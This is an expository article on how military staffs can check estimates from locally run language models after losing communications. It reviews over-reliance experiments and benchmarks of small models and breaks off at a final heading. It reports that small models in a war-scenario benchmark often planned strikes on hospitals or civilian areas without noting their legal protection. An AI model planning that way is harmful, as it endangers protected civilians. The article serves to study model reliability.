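# Checking Language-Model Estimates When Field Units Lose Communications

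## What a staff loses when the link goes down

A military staff is the group of officers and sergeants who gather information for a commander and turn it into advice. Much of that advice comes as estimates, which the commander uses to make decisions. Each estimate is a staff section's reasoned assessment of one part of the situation, such as the enemy, supply, the ground or the state of its own forces. Armed forces have begun to put large language models, the software behind chatbots, on laptops and field servers to help with this work. These models keep running after jamming or damage cuts the unit off, but most of the databases and analysts that could expose a mistake in their answers are at the other end of the broken link.

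### Estimates, and how a connected staff checks one

US Army staffs keep running estimates. Army doctrine, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), defines a running estimate as "the continuous assessment of the current situation", which the staff uses to judge whether the present operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next one is supportable. Each staff section keeps its own. For example, the intelligence section tracks the enemy, and the logistics section tracks fuel and ammunition. A full estimate contains facts, assumptions, the status of friendly units two echelons down, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks.

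The article, written mostly by Army trainers who observe headquarters in exercises, criticizes staffs for bringing commanders raw numbers instead of leading with a conclusion. It gives the example of 2+4+3=9, where the commander needs the nine, but the staff must be able to "show their work" so that someone can verify it. The example can be extended to the inputs. Anyone can check the addition, but only a record or a witness can settle whether the four was correct, such as whether the fuel convoy arrived. A language model can write out the answer and the working in seconds, but this doesn't make the four any more certain.

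Suppose a model drafts a logistics estimate that gives a brigade enough fuel for two more days of advance. With a working link, an officer can query the supply database for the last reported stocks, or look at a live feed to see whether the tanker trucks are where the estimate puts them. An analyst at a higher headquarters may know that the resupply point has moved, and the neighbouring brigade, which uses the same road, can compare its own figures.

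Most of what a staff loses is reach-back, meaning a field unit's use of databases, feeds and analysts located elsewhere, over a communications link. The US Air Force relied on it heavily in the 2000s. *Beyond Reachback* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes how aircraft over the war zone sent data to analysts in the United States, who interpreted it, sent the result back and stood by for commanders' questions. Commanders could therefore challenge the analysts as well as receive their reports. *Operation Reachback*, from the same magazine, reports that units in the United States sent more than 30,000 intelligence reports forward during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

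Large headquarters now draw on far more data sources. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, David Wiltse, the chief data and AI officer of US European Command, says that the command's shared picture of the situation went from about three authoritative sources to about 200 live ones in eight to ten months. He adds that most of the data the command needs "comes from someplace else". Several of these sources may repeat the same original report, so a staff can't count each one as an independent check, but nearly all of them need a working link.

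### How links fail

In *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, Chan, Santry and Hawkins sort the causes of lost communications into hostile, environmental and technical, and add policy as another. An enemy can jam a radio by flooding its frequency with noise, or destroy the equipment. A mountain can block the signal, and hardware can fail. A commander can also order radio silence so that the enemy cannot find the unit by its transmissions.

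Chan and his co-authors, who work for US and British defence bodies, also separate planned cuts from unplanned ones. Before a planned cut, a commander can hand authority to subordinates, and staff can copy files and put their open questions to the analysts. A sudden cut allows none of that, and the staff may not notice it. According to the paper, soldiers often do not realise that their handheld radios are impaired. If the cut goes unnoticed, an officer who compares the model's estimate with a map display that stopped updating forty minutes ago will wrongly think that the estimate has passed a test.

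*Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a US Army exercise held in Colorado in April and May 2026. Engineers wired a small device into the communications systems of key vehicles to imitate the jamming of satellite and cellular links. Soldiers had to work out whether the cause was a broken cable, dead hardware or an attack, and then switch to fallback systems in a prepared order. Reports up the chain of command about overcoming interference rose from the usual two or three to hundreds. Feeney writes for the centre that built the device, and the number of reports shows how often soldiers met trouble but doesn't measure how well they made decisions during it. The engineers also noted that destroying the nearest jammer leaves others farther away, which go on jamming at lower intensity. Degraded links may therefore be more common than dead ones.

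Links can also fail without jamming. In July 2025 a software failure at Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukrainian units rely, took the system down along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Hunder (2025), in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that pools drone video, as saying that without the internet the ability to fight "is practically gone". But Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that crews still flew their missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Brovdi's account is more relevant to a staff with a model on a laptop, which can also keep working but with less information. A longer disruption began on 5 February 2026, when Starlink's owner, SpaceX, cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine. Russian units fell back on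 mainly traditional means of communication for several days, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw.

Planners treat lost communications as normal. Andrew Metrick, a defence fellow at a Washington think tank, told a conference that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail" (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). US forces call the whole range of these conditions DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited.

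DDIL is too broad a term to describe how a unit can check an estimate. A unit with no link cannot ask anyone anything. A narrow link is always open but passes only voice or short text, so the officer can ask an analyst one question and get an answer, but not the imagery behind it. An intermittent link may carry plenty of data while it is up, but the officer has to wait for the next window, and the commander may have to decide before it opens. A unit under radio silence can sometimes still receive broadcasts, so it may get new reports even though it cannot send questions.

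Chan and his co-authors point out that when the link returns, different parts of the network will hold incomplete, outdated or conflicting data, and that timestamps are critical for putting it back in order.

### A model that runs on the unit's own machine

A locally hosted model is a language model that runs entirely on hardware the unit carries. Dan Tadross, head of public sector at the AI company Scale AI, argues for one in the Nextgov article. Against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare, he says, he would not be able to radio back, so "maybe there is a smaller-parameter model that could run on a laptop". Scale AI has Pentagon contracts for this kind of work, but his argument does not depend on his authority. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examined what a military could build on Microsoft's commercial cloud and found "severe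 concern" over access and over operations security, meaning what an enemy might learn from the traffic.

Memory limits the size of the language model a staff can run on a laptop. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the computer has to run through to produce each fragment of text. The weights must sit in fast memory, and a laptop has little of it. At the common precision of 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion fills about 140, before any allowance for the text it is working on. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision. At four bits per weight, the same two models need roughly 4 and 35 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop can hold the smaller one and a very well-equipped laptop can hold the larger. The rounding alters the model's calculations and can reduce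 its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

Small models also tend to hold fewer facts from their training, and no model of any size learned in training where the fuel trucks are today. Local retrieval is the usual remedy. It works like this:

1. While the unit still has a link, someone loads documents onto the machine: orders, manuals, supply returns, recent reports. Software cuts them into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning.
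2. An officer types a question, and the software turns that into numbers in the same way.
3. The software finds the few passages whose numbers lie closest to those of the question.
4. The model receives these passages together with the question and writes an answer from them, often with a pointer to the passages it used.

Only the loading in the first step may need a link; everything after it runs on the machine alone. The officer can easily open the passage and check whether the model reported it correctly, but this doesn't show whether the passage is still current. A brigade could still run out of fuel on Thursday if its staff relies on an accurate quote from Tuesday's fuel return.

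### Which checks survive

The entries in the table follow from what each check needs in order to work. They are reasoning, not the results of a trial.

| Check | Full link | Thin link (narrow or intermittent) | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query a remote database | Yes | Partly: short queries, late replies | No |
| Watch a live feed | Yes | Partly: position or text reports, seldom video | No |
| Question an analyst at a higher headquarters | Yes, with follow-up | Partly: a short question, perhaps one round | No |
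| Compare with a neighbouring unit | Yes | Yes, by voice or text | Only face to face or by messenger |
| Search documents on the unit's own machine | Yes, current | Yes, but ageing between updates | Yes, as old as the last update |
| Redo a sum, or measure a route on a paper map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send someone to look or count | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the report may have to come back on foot |
| Ask a second qualified person in the same headquarters | If there is one | If there is one | If there is one |

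Redoing the arithmetic and searching stored documents are two of the checks a unit can still make when it loses all communications. They test whether the estimate is consistent with itself and with the information the unit already had, so they will catch a miscalculation or a misquoted manual but miss the loss of a bridge that morning. To find that out, the unit must send a patrol, which takes hours and may meet the enemy. Checking against a paper map also requires people who can read one, a skill armies no longer take for granted. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reports a renewed emphasis on such basic skills for battlefields where soldiers may have neither GPS nor radio.

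### Three different losses

A cut link causes three separate problems rather than a single lack of data, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The model loses fresh input. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a platoon leader reports the platoon's position every minute over a radio that works only some of the time. They suggest that when reports stop, software could work out a likely position from the last known one and the platoon's probable movements. This is a sensible stopgap, but if nobody labels that position as a guess, it goes into the next estimate in the same form as a report, and the model treats it as fact.

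When the link goes down, the officer reading a model's estimate also loses the outside evidence needed to check it. The model may have received everything relevant an hour before the cut and be right about the fuel, but the officer has no way of telling. The officer may also have access to evidence that isn't in any file on the laptop, such as an account from a driver who has just come up the road.

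The staff also loses a second qualified person, and many units had few to begin with. *Fighting for Intelligence in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Appelhans, Liesmann et al., 2026) reports that only five of the US Army's eleven active divisions have a full intelligence and electronic warfare battalion. The other six have a company without significant analytic capability, and most combat brigades lack the analysts to process what their own drones and sensors collect. When the cells that process and distribute intelligence were degraded or notionally destroyed in a July 2025 exercise, the 101st Airborne Division's intelligence work was severely disrupted and critical decisions came late. Appelhans and his colleagues are arguing for a new kind of battalion, so they have reason to stress the shortage. The exercise also removed the analysts themselves rather than the link to them, though the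 effect on a brigade that relies on those analysts may be much the same.

Even if the unit could carry a database, the database would not fully replace such a person. Tadross recalls from his time in the Marine Corps that records would show an aircraft had changed its route but not why, because the explanation was in a chat system and nobody had collected it. Someone who was in that chat could have explained the change. Asking the model again is a poor substitute. Johansson and Riihonen got different suggestions from Microsoft's Copilot on different days for no apparent reason, and even two matching answers would be based on the same outdated files.

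The officer with the fuel estimate has the model's conclusion, the explanation that came with it, whatever the unit can see for itself, and not much time. The explanation is the text a model gives in support of its answer, and it may or may not reflect how the model reached that answer. It takes the least effort to consult and is usually the most fluent of these sources. When outside checks are no longer available, does the officer rely more on the explanation, rely more on the unit's own observation, or stop relying on the model altogether?

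## Experiments on people given explanations, evidence or both

Researchers have tested, mostly on members of the public, how people treat a model's explanation when they can and can't check it. In a typical experiment, participants see a model's answer to a factual question. Some also get the model's explanation, some get source material, and some get both. The researchers plant wrong answers among the right ones and count how often participants accept them, an error called over-reliance. Rejecting a correct estimate can also harm a staff, so the better experiments count both errors.

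### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, ran the experiment closest to the situation of a staff using a model on a laptop. They had 208 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, judge eight claims from fact-checking sites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The team chose the model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, partly because it can run locally. Its 14 billion weights would take up about 7 gigabytes at four bits each, so many laptops could hold it.

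The experiment varied the type of explanation, whether the model's verdict was correct, and whether its certainty was above or below 50%. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, but saw correct and incorrect verdicts at both levels of certainty. The first group read verdict explanations, which supported the model's verdict with quotations from the evidence. The second group read uncertainty explanations, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the model's certainty. The third group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes on the same screen.

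In early pilot sessions, the team asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants tended to read the documents and ignore the model. After these sessions, the team changed the task so that participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, with five minutes per claim. When the time ran out, the documents and the explanation disappeared and the participant had to decide.

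Of the 208 people, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. People with an explanation read less. In the group without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who had uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who had verdict explanations.

Participants accepted correct advice 73.4% of the time and wrong advice 35.7% of the time. For wrong advice, the rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with a verdict explanation and 32.1% with an uncertainty explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the final version of the experiment, gives p = .307 for this comparison. Differences at least this large would turn up about three times in ten even if explanations had no effect. Explanations may still have had some effect, because the team recruited enough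 people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one that might matter to a commander.

Participants who trusted the system more also used its explanations more (r = .26) and the evidence less (r = −.29). Both correlations are weak, with trust accounting for only 7% of the variation in explanation use and 8% in evidence use. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so it is unclear whether trust led them to use the evidence less or using it less gave them fewer reasons for distrust.

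A third trust result looks unreliable. Warren and colleagues report that higher trust went with accepting more of the AI's advice across all participants (r = .425), but that the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. Pooling groups can reverse a correlation when their averages are far apart, but these groups had nearly the same averages on both measures, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

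### When the explanation is all there is

Warren's participants could always open the documents if an explanation looked wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had earlier tested people who had only an explanation. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and gave each group different help. Each person got 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had found, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

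On average, people who read explanations judged 74% of claims correctly in about one minute each, while people who read the ten paragraphs judged 73% correctly in two and a half minutes. The results look different when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
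| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and an explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people given its explanation did worse than people given no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and went along with it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when explanations help. If a model is right in a share p of cases, people with its explanation will be right in 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) of cases, and people with the paragraphs in 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p). The explanation is therefore the better aid on average when p is above about 0.70, and the paragraphs are better when it is lower. The explanation is better than no help when p is above 0.35. These thresholds are only approximate because each group had 16 people, and they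 assume that people would read explanations the same way however accurate the model was.

The 70% threshold matters to a staff that has lost contact with its units because its model works from files that get older every hour. Si and colleagues saw a similar problem when the search system missed some of the evidence a claim needed. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80.4% when the evidence was complete and 67.6%, just below the threshold, when it was incomplete. People who read the incomplete paragraphs also did worse, so showing the files to an officer wouldn't make up for a gap in them.

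GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same pattern appears with newer models. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at Australia's national science agency set a task that resembles staff work. Participants checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model small enough to run on a good laptop.

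Participants given explanations worked quickly and felt confident, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Those given three paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and judged the answers about as well. There were early signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, for which the full article may be safer. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which made the test harder than ordinary use. Sometimes the model instead explained why an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations in.

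A unit can reproduce the three-paragraph condition without a network, because local retrieval already finds such passages before the model answers. The software only has to show them to the officer.

### Links that people rarely open

Many commercial systems put links to sources below an answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links, both separately and together, in a study of 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers asked participants not to search for themselves.

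With neither an explanation nor links, people agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time. An explanation alone raised this to 82.8%, links alone lowered it to 68.2%, and both gave 76.9%. The percentages are high partly because the team chose questions most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded plausible.

Participants opened a link in 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Those who opened links may already have been more careful.

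Each participant got links with four of the answers and none with the other four, in random order. Their access to sources therefore came and went between questions, a little like working over an intermittent connection. Some took missing links as a warning, and 29 said they had gone against Theta for that reason. One wrote, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer." But as a group, participants still accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones when they had no links.

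An officer who is cut off can still ask the model follow-up questions, which Kim and colleagues also studied in preliminary sessions with 16 people using ChatGPT. Participants changed their answer after follow-up questions in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that follow-up questions may reassure people more than they correct them.

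### Explanations that can be checked on the spot

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) identifies conditions in which explanations made people accept fewer wrong answers. Across five studies, 731 people tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

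The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, an idea close to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. They varied the costs and benefits one at a time:

- **Difficulty of the task.** In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference, although the team had predicted one for the medium size. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Solving such a maze alone takes a lot of effort, and tracing a path takes much less.
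- **Cost of the explanation.** Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They over-relied more than people with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation.
- **Obviousness of the error.** In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed a wrong suggestion there, but only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

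The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up more for a path on a maze of medium difficulty than on an easy one, and more for a highlighted explanation than for a written one.

The maze explanation is self-contained, meaning that readers can check it with what they already have. Similarly, an officer can check a proposed route against a paper map. The claim that a brigade has two days of fuel is source-dependent, because someone has to look up the stock report behind it. When the link goes down, the officer can't do that, like a participant who can still see the highlighted path but no longer the walls. Officers have much stronger reasons than 50 cents to get the answer right, but this will only help when they have something to check it against.

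People also miss errors that they could catch without any source, by careful reading or simple division. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions like this in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 83.3% when the explanation was consistent to 69.7% when it contradicted itself.

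### Arguing both sides and explaining doubt

Si and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no outside source. They had ChatGPT write one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and showed people both. Compared with showing only ChatGPT's ordinary explanation, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong. It lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% when the explanation was right, because they had to work out which argument to believe.

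By the same rough calculation as before, arguing both sides gives more correct decisions overall only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. A commander might still prefer it if acting on a wrong estimate would do far more harm than doubting a right one. But the two arguments can contradict each other on facts, and a unit that has lost its link may have no records to show which version is made up. For example, one false claim put the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking as fact when arguing for the claim, but gave the correct ranking of fifth when arguing against it.

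Longer debates have since given a more encouraging result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known technologies. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the results. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's judgments by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which may be useful to a headquarters with more than one officer available. But 57.6% on a question with two possible answers isn't far above guessing, and Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than the 8-billion-weight models that fit on ordinary laptops. It is unknown whether a small model can argue well enough to help.

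A model can also explain what it is unsure about, but there is little evidence from human experiments that this helps. In Warren's experiment, participants given uncertainty explanations accepted wrong advice least often, but the difference could have been due to chance, and some found the explanations contradictory or confusing. The plain certainty percentage had a clearer effect. People used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. This helps only if the model tends to be right when its certainty is high. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance.

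Sun describes the method that produced these uncertainty explanations and a separate test of how people rated them. Raters generally preferred them to explanations from a simpler prompt. Sun also compared two versions of the method. Raters found one version more helpful, but its explanations were less faithful to the conflicts in the evidence that made the model uncertain. A staff that picks the explanations its officers like best could therefore get a less accurate account of why the model is uncertain.

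### Why the findings differ

Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers in the experiments by Si, Kim and Irons, but fewer in the hardest mazes. In Warren's experiment, explanations had no measurable effect on how many wrong answers people accepted. Warren and colleagues think this may be because participants had access to evidence. They could compare the explanation with the documents, and several said they caught the model's errors that way. Most of the other findings are consistent with this. Irons's explanation group had no article to open, and most of Kim's participants had links but didn't use them.

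Access to the evidence can't fully explain these results, though. Si's participants who had both the paragraphs and an explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, and most of them said they had based their judgment on the paragraphs. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With groups of 16, that gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the amount of reading may have mattered. Si's participants faced ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, while Warren's had two documents on the same screen and explanations that quoted the relevant lines. People may resist a wrong explanation best when comparing it with its source takes little effort, which would also fit the maze results. No experiment here varied that effort while keeping the task and the documents the same.

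The studies also offered participants different choices. Si's and Kim's participants had to pick one answer or the other, so random guessing would have led them to agree with half of the wrong answers. Warren's participants could choose "do more research" without penalty. Having that option lowers acceptance of both good and bad advice, and Warren's participants declined about 27% of the correct advice. Warren's figure of 35.7% therefore isn't directly comparable with Kim's 78.2%, and it gives little idea of what people do when they have to pick an answer.

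### The missing condition

None of these experiments tested people who had just lost access to sources but could still read the model's explanation, as a staff could after losing its link. Warren's participants kept their documents until time ran out, then lost both the documents and the explanation. Si's and Irons's explanation groups never had sources. Sun acknowledges that Warren's design can't show the effect of explanations alone, and calls for experiments that vary the amount of evidence available and the users' expertise.

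Recent experiments have mostly let participants consult sources freely. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for example, participants checking a conversational agent's answers could use any source they liked. Preprints from 2025 and 2026 include no obvious example of an experiment that removes or delays sources partway through, or that tests service members under those conditions, though military or psychology journals may have published one.

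It isn't clear which way the result would go. People who have checked a model for weeks and found it reliable may keep trusting it after communications are cut, and so accept more errors than people who never had sources. They may instead become wary, as some of Kim's participants did, and reject good estimates along with bad ones. Or earlier checking may have taught them where the model tends to fail, in which case they would do better than people who never had sources.

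With modest changes, Warren's experiment could test how people judge claims after losing the documents. One group could judge a first set of claims with the documents and a second set without them, while a comparison group worked without documents throughout. Both groups would keep the explanations and have to accept or reject each verdict. In another version, participants could keep documents that had gone out of date, with only some of them told so. The rest would be like staff who haven't noticed that communications were cut. Delivering the documents two minutes late would imitate an intermittent link.

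### From crowdworkers to a staff

Most of these participants were crowdworkers who earned roughly $12 to $15 an hour for judging claims that did not affect them. Warren and colleagues say domain experts may use explanations differently.

Expertise could help, since a logistics officer knows roughly how much fuel a brigade burns in a day and can reject an absurd figure without a database. Warren's participants, by contrast, had no previous knowledge of the claim in 58% of cases. What people think they know can also mislead them. In 46.4% of the cases where Si's participants rejected a correct explanation, they were relying on personal knowledge or a guess. One misjudged a claim about a music room at Alcatraz because of a half-remembered tour of the prison. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite research that found cognitive biases in medicine, judicial sentencing and national intelligence, so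 training doesn't remove the problem.

The stakes are higher for an officer, and the maze rewards suggest that people check more when being right is worth more to them. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their results carry over directly to high-stakes decisions, and none of these experiments tried to reproduce the fatigue or danger of a field headquarters. A staff does have the advantage that one officer can ask another to check an estimate.

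The material in these experiments differs from staff work more than the participants differ from staff officers. A fact-checked news claim has a settled answer, and Warren's team told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. A military estimate may concern what an enemy will do tomorrow, and the reports behind it may be old, mistaken or deceptive. Warren's team also removed the sources' names, and some participants then took statistics as a sign of credibility. Officers might do the same, since military estimates are full of numbers. An officer has better grounds for judging a report if the software shows which unit sent it and when.

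Wrong answers were also unusually common in the experiments. Half the answers were wrong in Warren's and Kim's, and 20% to 30% were wrong in most of the others. An officer whose model errs once in fifty answers will have little practice at catching errors, and may be less alert than a crowdworker who has just seen three in a row.

The finding most likely to carry over to field units is that people read less of the evidence when an explanation is available, because they don't have to be unusually ignorant or careless to do so. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Warren's low rate of over-reliance is the riskiest to apply, since the participants could open documents with one click and could always ask for more research.

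## Tests of small models on incomplete and conflicting information

Over-reliance on a model does more damage when the model is wrong more often. A staff that has lost its link can expect more errors because its model has to be small enough to run on the unit's own hardware, and because the reports fed to the model soon become incomplete and start to conflict. Researchers have studied both problems by having models analyse past battles or invented crises and scoring the results.

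### Small models on past battles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios for *WARBENCH* from conflicts since 1945. For the largest wars, they chose one local engagement so that the model had to make a tactical decision rather than run a whole war. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and threw out any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. Their printed example resembles the 2008 battle of N'Djamena in Chad. Rebels have seized a six-storey building that overlooks a government force's only supply road, and a crowded maternity hospital stands right behind the building. The force has four tanks with 18 main-gun rounds between them, and the model has to write a plan to reopen the road.

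Nine models wrote plans. Three were commercial models that run in data centres (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models, and three were small models (Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B). The small models have roughly 3 to 4 billion weights, and the team ran them on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Three of the larger models scored each plan out of ten against a checklist. A plan could earn three points for its choice of targets, three for its use of forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The decision-quality score is this total divided by ten. A separate compliance score is the share of the plan's legally sensitive choices that complied with the laws of war.

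Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on decision quality, at 0.84. The large open models averaged between 0.65 and 0.71, and the small ones between 0.17 and 0.22. Even in open desert, where every model did well compared with its own results elsewhere, no small model scored above 0.39. Compliance was 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 31% and 38.5% for the small models, which often ordered strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

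The scores show how badly a very small model can do at this work, but they probably understate how well a model that a unit could carry now would perform. Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B date from 2024, and a laptop like this one can hold much larger models, such as one with 20 billion weights stored at four bits each.

### What lower precision costs

Li and colleagues also ran the small models on all 136 scenarios at three levels of precision. Each cell in the table gives decision quality, then compliance.

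| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22, 35.0% | 0.18, 23.5% | 0.12, 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19, 38.5% | 0.18, 27.0% | 0.15, 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17, 31.0% | 0.15, 19.0% | 0.10, 7.5% |

With four-bit storage, Phi-3 Mini lost nearly half its decision quality, falling from about two points to about one on the ten-point checklist. Qwen3.5-4B lost less than half a point. Four-bit storage also cut Phi-3 Mini's average time per decision from 28.5 to 18.4 seconds.

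Each halving of precision lowered every model's compliance by 11.5 to 12.5 percentage points, which looks more like a steady decline than the collapse at four bits that Li and colleagues describe. The drop at 8 bits is odd, since engineers usually expect 8-bit storage to change a model's answers very little. Someone should repeat the measurement before a staff treats the result as a general rule.

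The experiment also leaves out the main reason to use quantization, which is to fit a bigger model into the same memory. A model with 4 billion weights at 16 bits and one with 16 billion weights at 4 bits both take up 8 gigabytes. A unit choosing between them would learn more from comparing them directly than from seeing how quantization affects one small model.

### Missing reports and conflicting reports

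The team simulated missing reports by deleting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in each scenario. They simulated conflicting intelligence by replacing the same percentages of tactical details with contradictory reports from sources that seemed credible.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, to 0.74 with 40% missing, and to 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports lowered its score much sooner. With 40% of the details in conflict, it scored 0.48, a drop of more than two-fifths, compared with about an eighth when 40% of the sentences were missing. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06 at the same level of conflict. A stale file that contradicts a fresh report may therefore do a staff more harm than a gap in the files. Chan and his co-authors expect this kind of conflict when a broken network is restored.

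Some of this decline would happen to any planner, because one who never hears about the hospital can't plan around it. Li and colleagues tested no human planners, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the model's poor handling of incomplete information and how much from the missing information itself. The results for conflicting reports raise a similar doubt. If a false detail replaced the true one, the model could have spotted the conflict only by comparing the false detail with the rest of the text.

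Li and colleagues read the plans and found that when more than 40% of the text was missing, the models built their plans on whatever basic figures remained, without becoming cautious or asking for more information. If the terrain and the position of civilians had been deleted but the troop counts had not, the plan was often little more than a comparison of troop counts. The team calls this heuristic simplification. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one version and ignore the other.

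Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and their set-up encouraged it. The prompt required a detailed plan, and the checklist gave no points for asking a question or admitting doubt. An answer that consisted entirely of disclaimers lost many points. If the prompt had allowed it, a model might have replied more often that it first needed the civilians' locations.

### Asking models what they still need to know

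Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) later made that request directly. In *MA-Bench*, they had twenty models write a mission analysis, the document in which a US military staff defines its problem before anyone proposes a plan. One part lists what the commander still needs to know before deciding. Most of the team work at Scale AI, whose head of public sector argued for running models on laptops.

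The team gave each model ten invented crises, each described in a packet of ten to twelve documents. The packets were deliberately incomplete. Some reports were marked as unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and a model judge checked each brief the models wrote against them.

Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the briefs met only 31% of the requirements for the list of information still needed, the worst result among the twelve parts of the analysis. They met 72% of the requirements on limits to the operation, which the packets largely spelled out. So models often fail to identify gaps even when prompted to list them, which supports what Li and colleagues noticed in their plans.

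Gemma 4 31B, the open model closest to a practical size for field use, ranked last of the twenty models. It scored 0.302 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, while the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574. At four bits, Gemma's weights would take up about 16 gigabytes, so a very well-equipped laptop or a small server could hold them.

Gemma's briefs differed from Muse Spark's mostly in what they left out. Gemma's contained 32% of the required content, and Muse Spark's contained 59%. Of the specific mistakes the experts had listed, Gemma made 4.5 per brief and Muse Spark made 3.5. Seven other models made more than Gemma. Gemma's briefs were the shortest in the comparison, averaging 1,663 words under a limit of 3,000, so a prompt that demanded more detail might recover some of the missing content.

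### Why a reader may not notice

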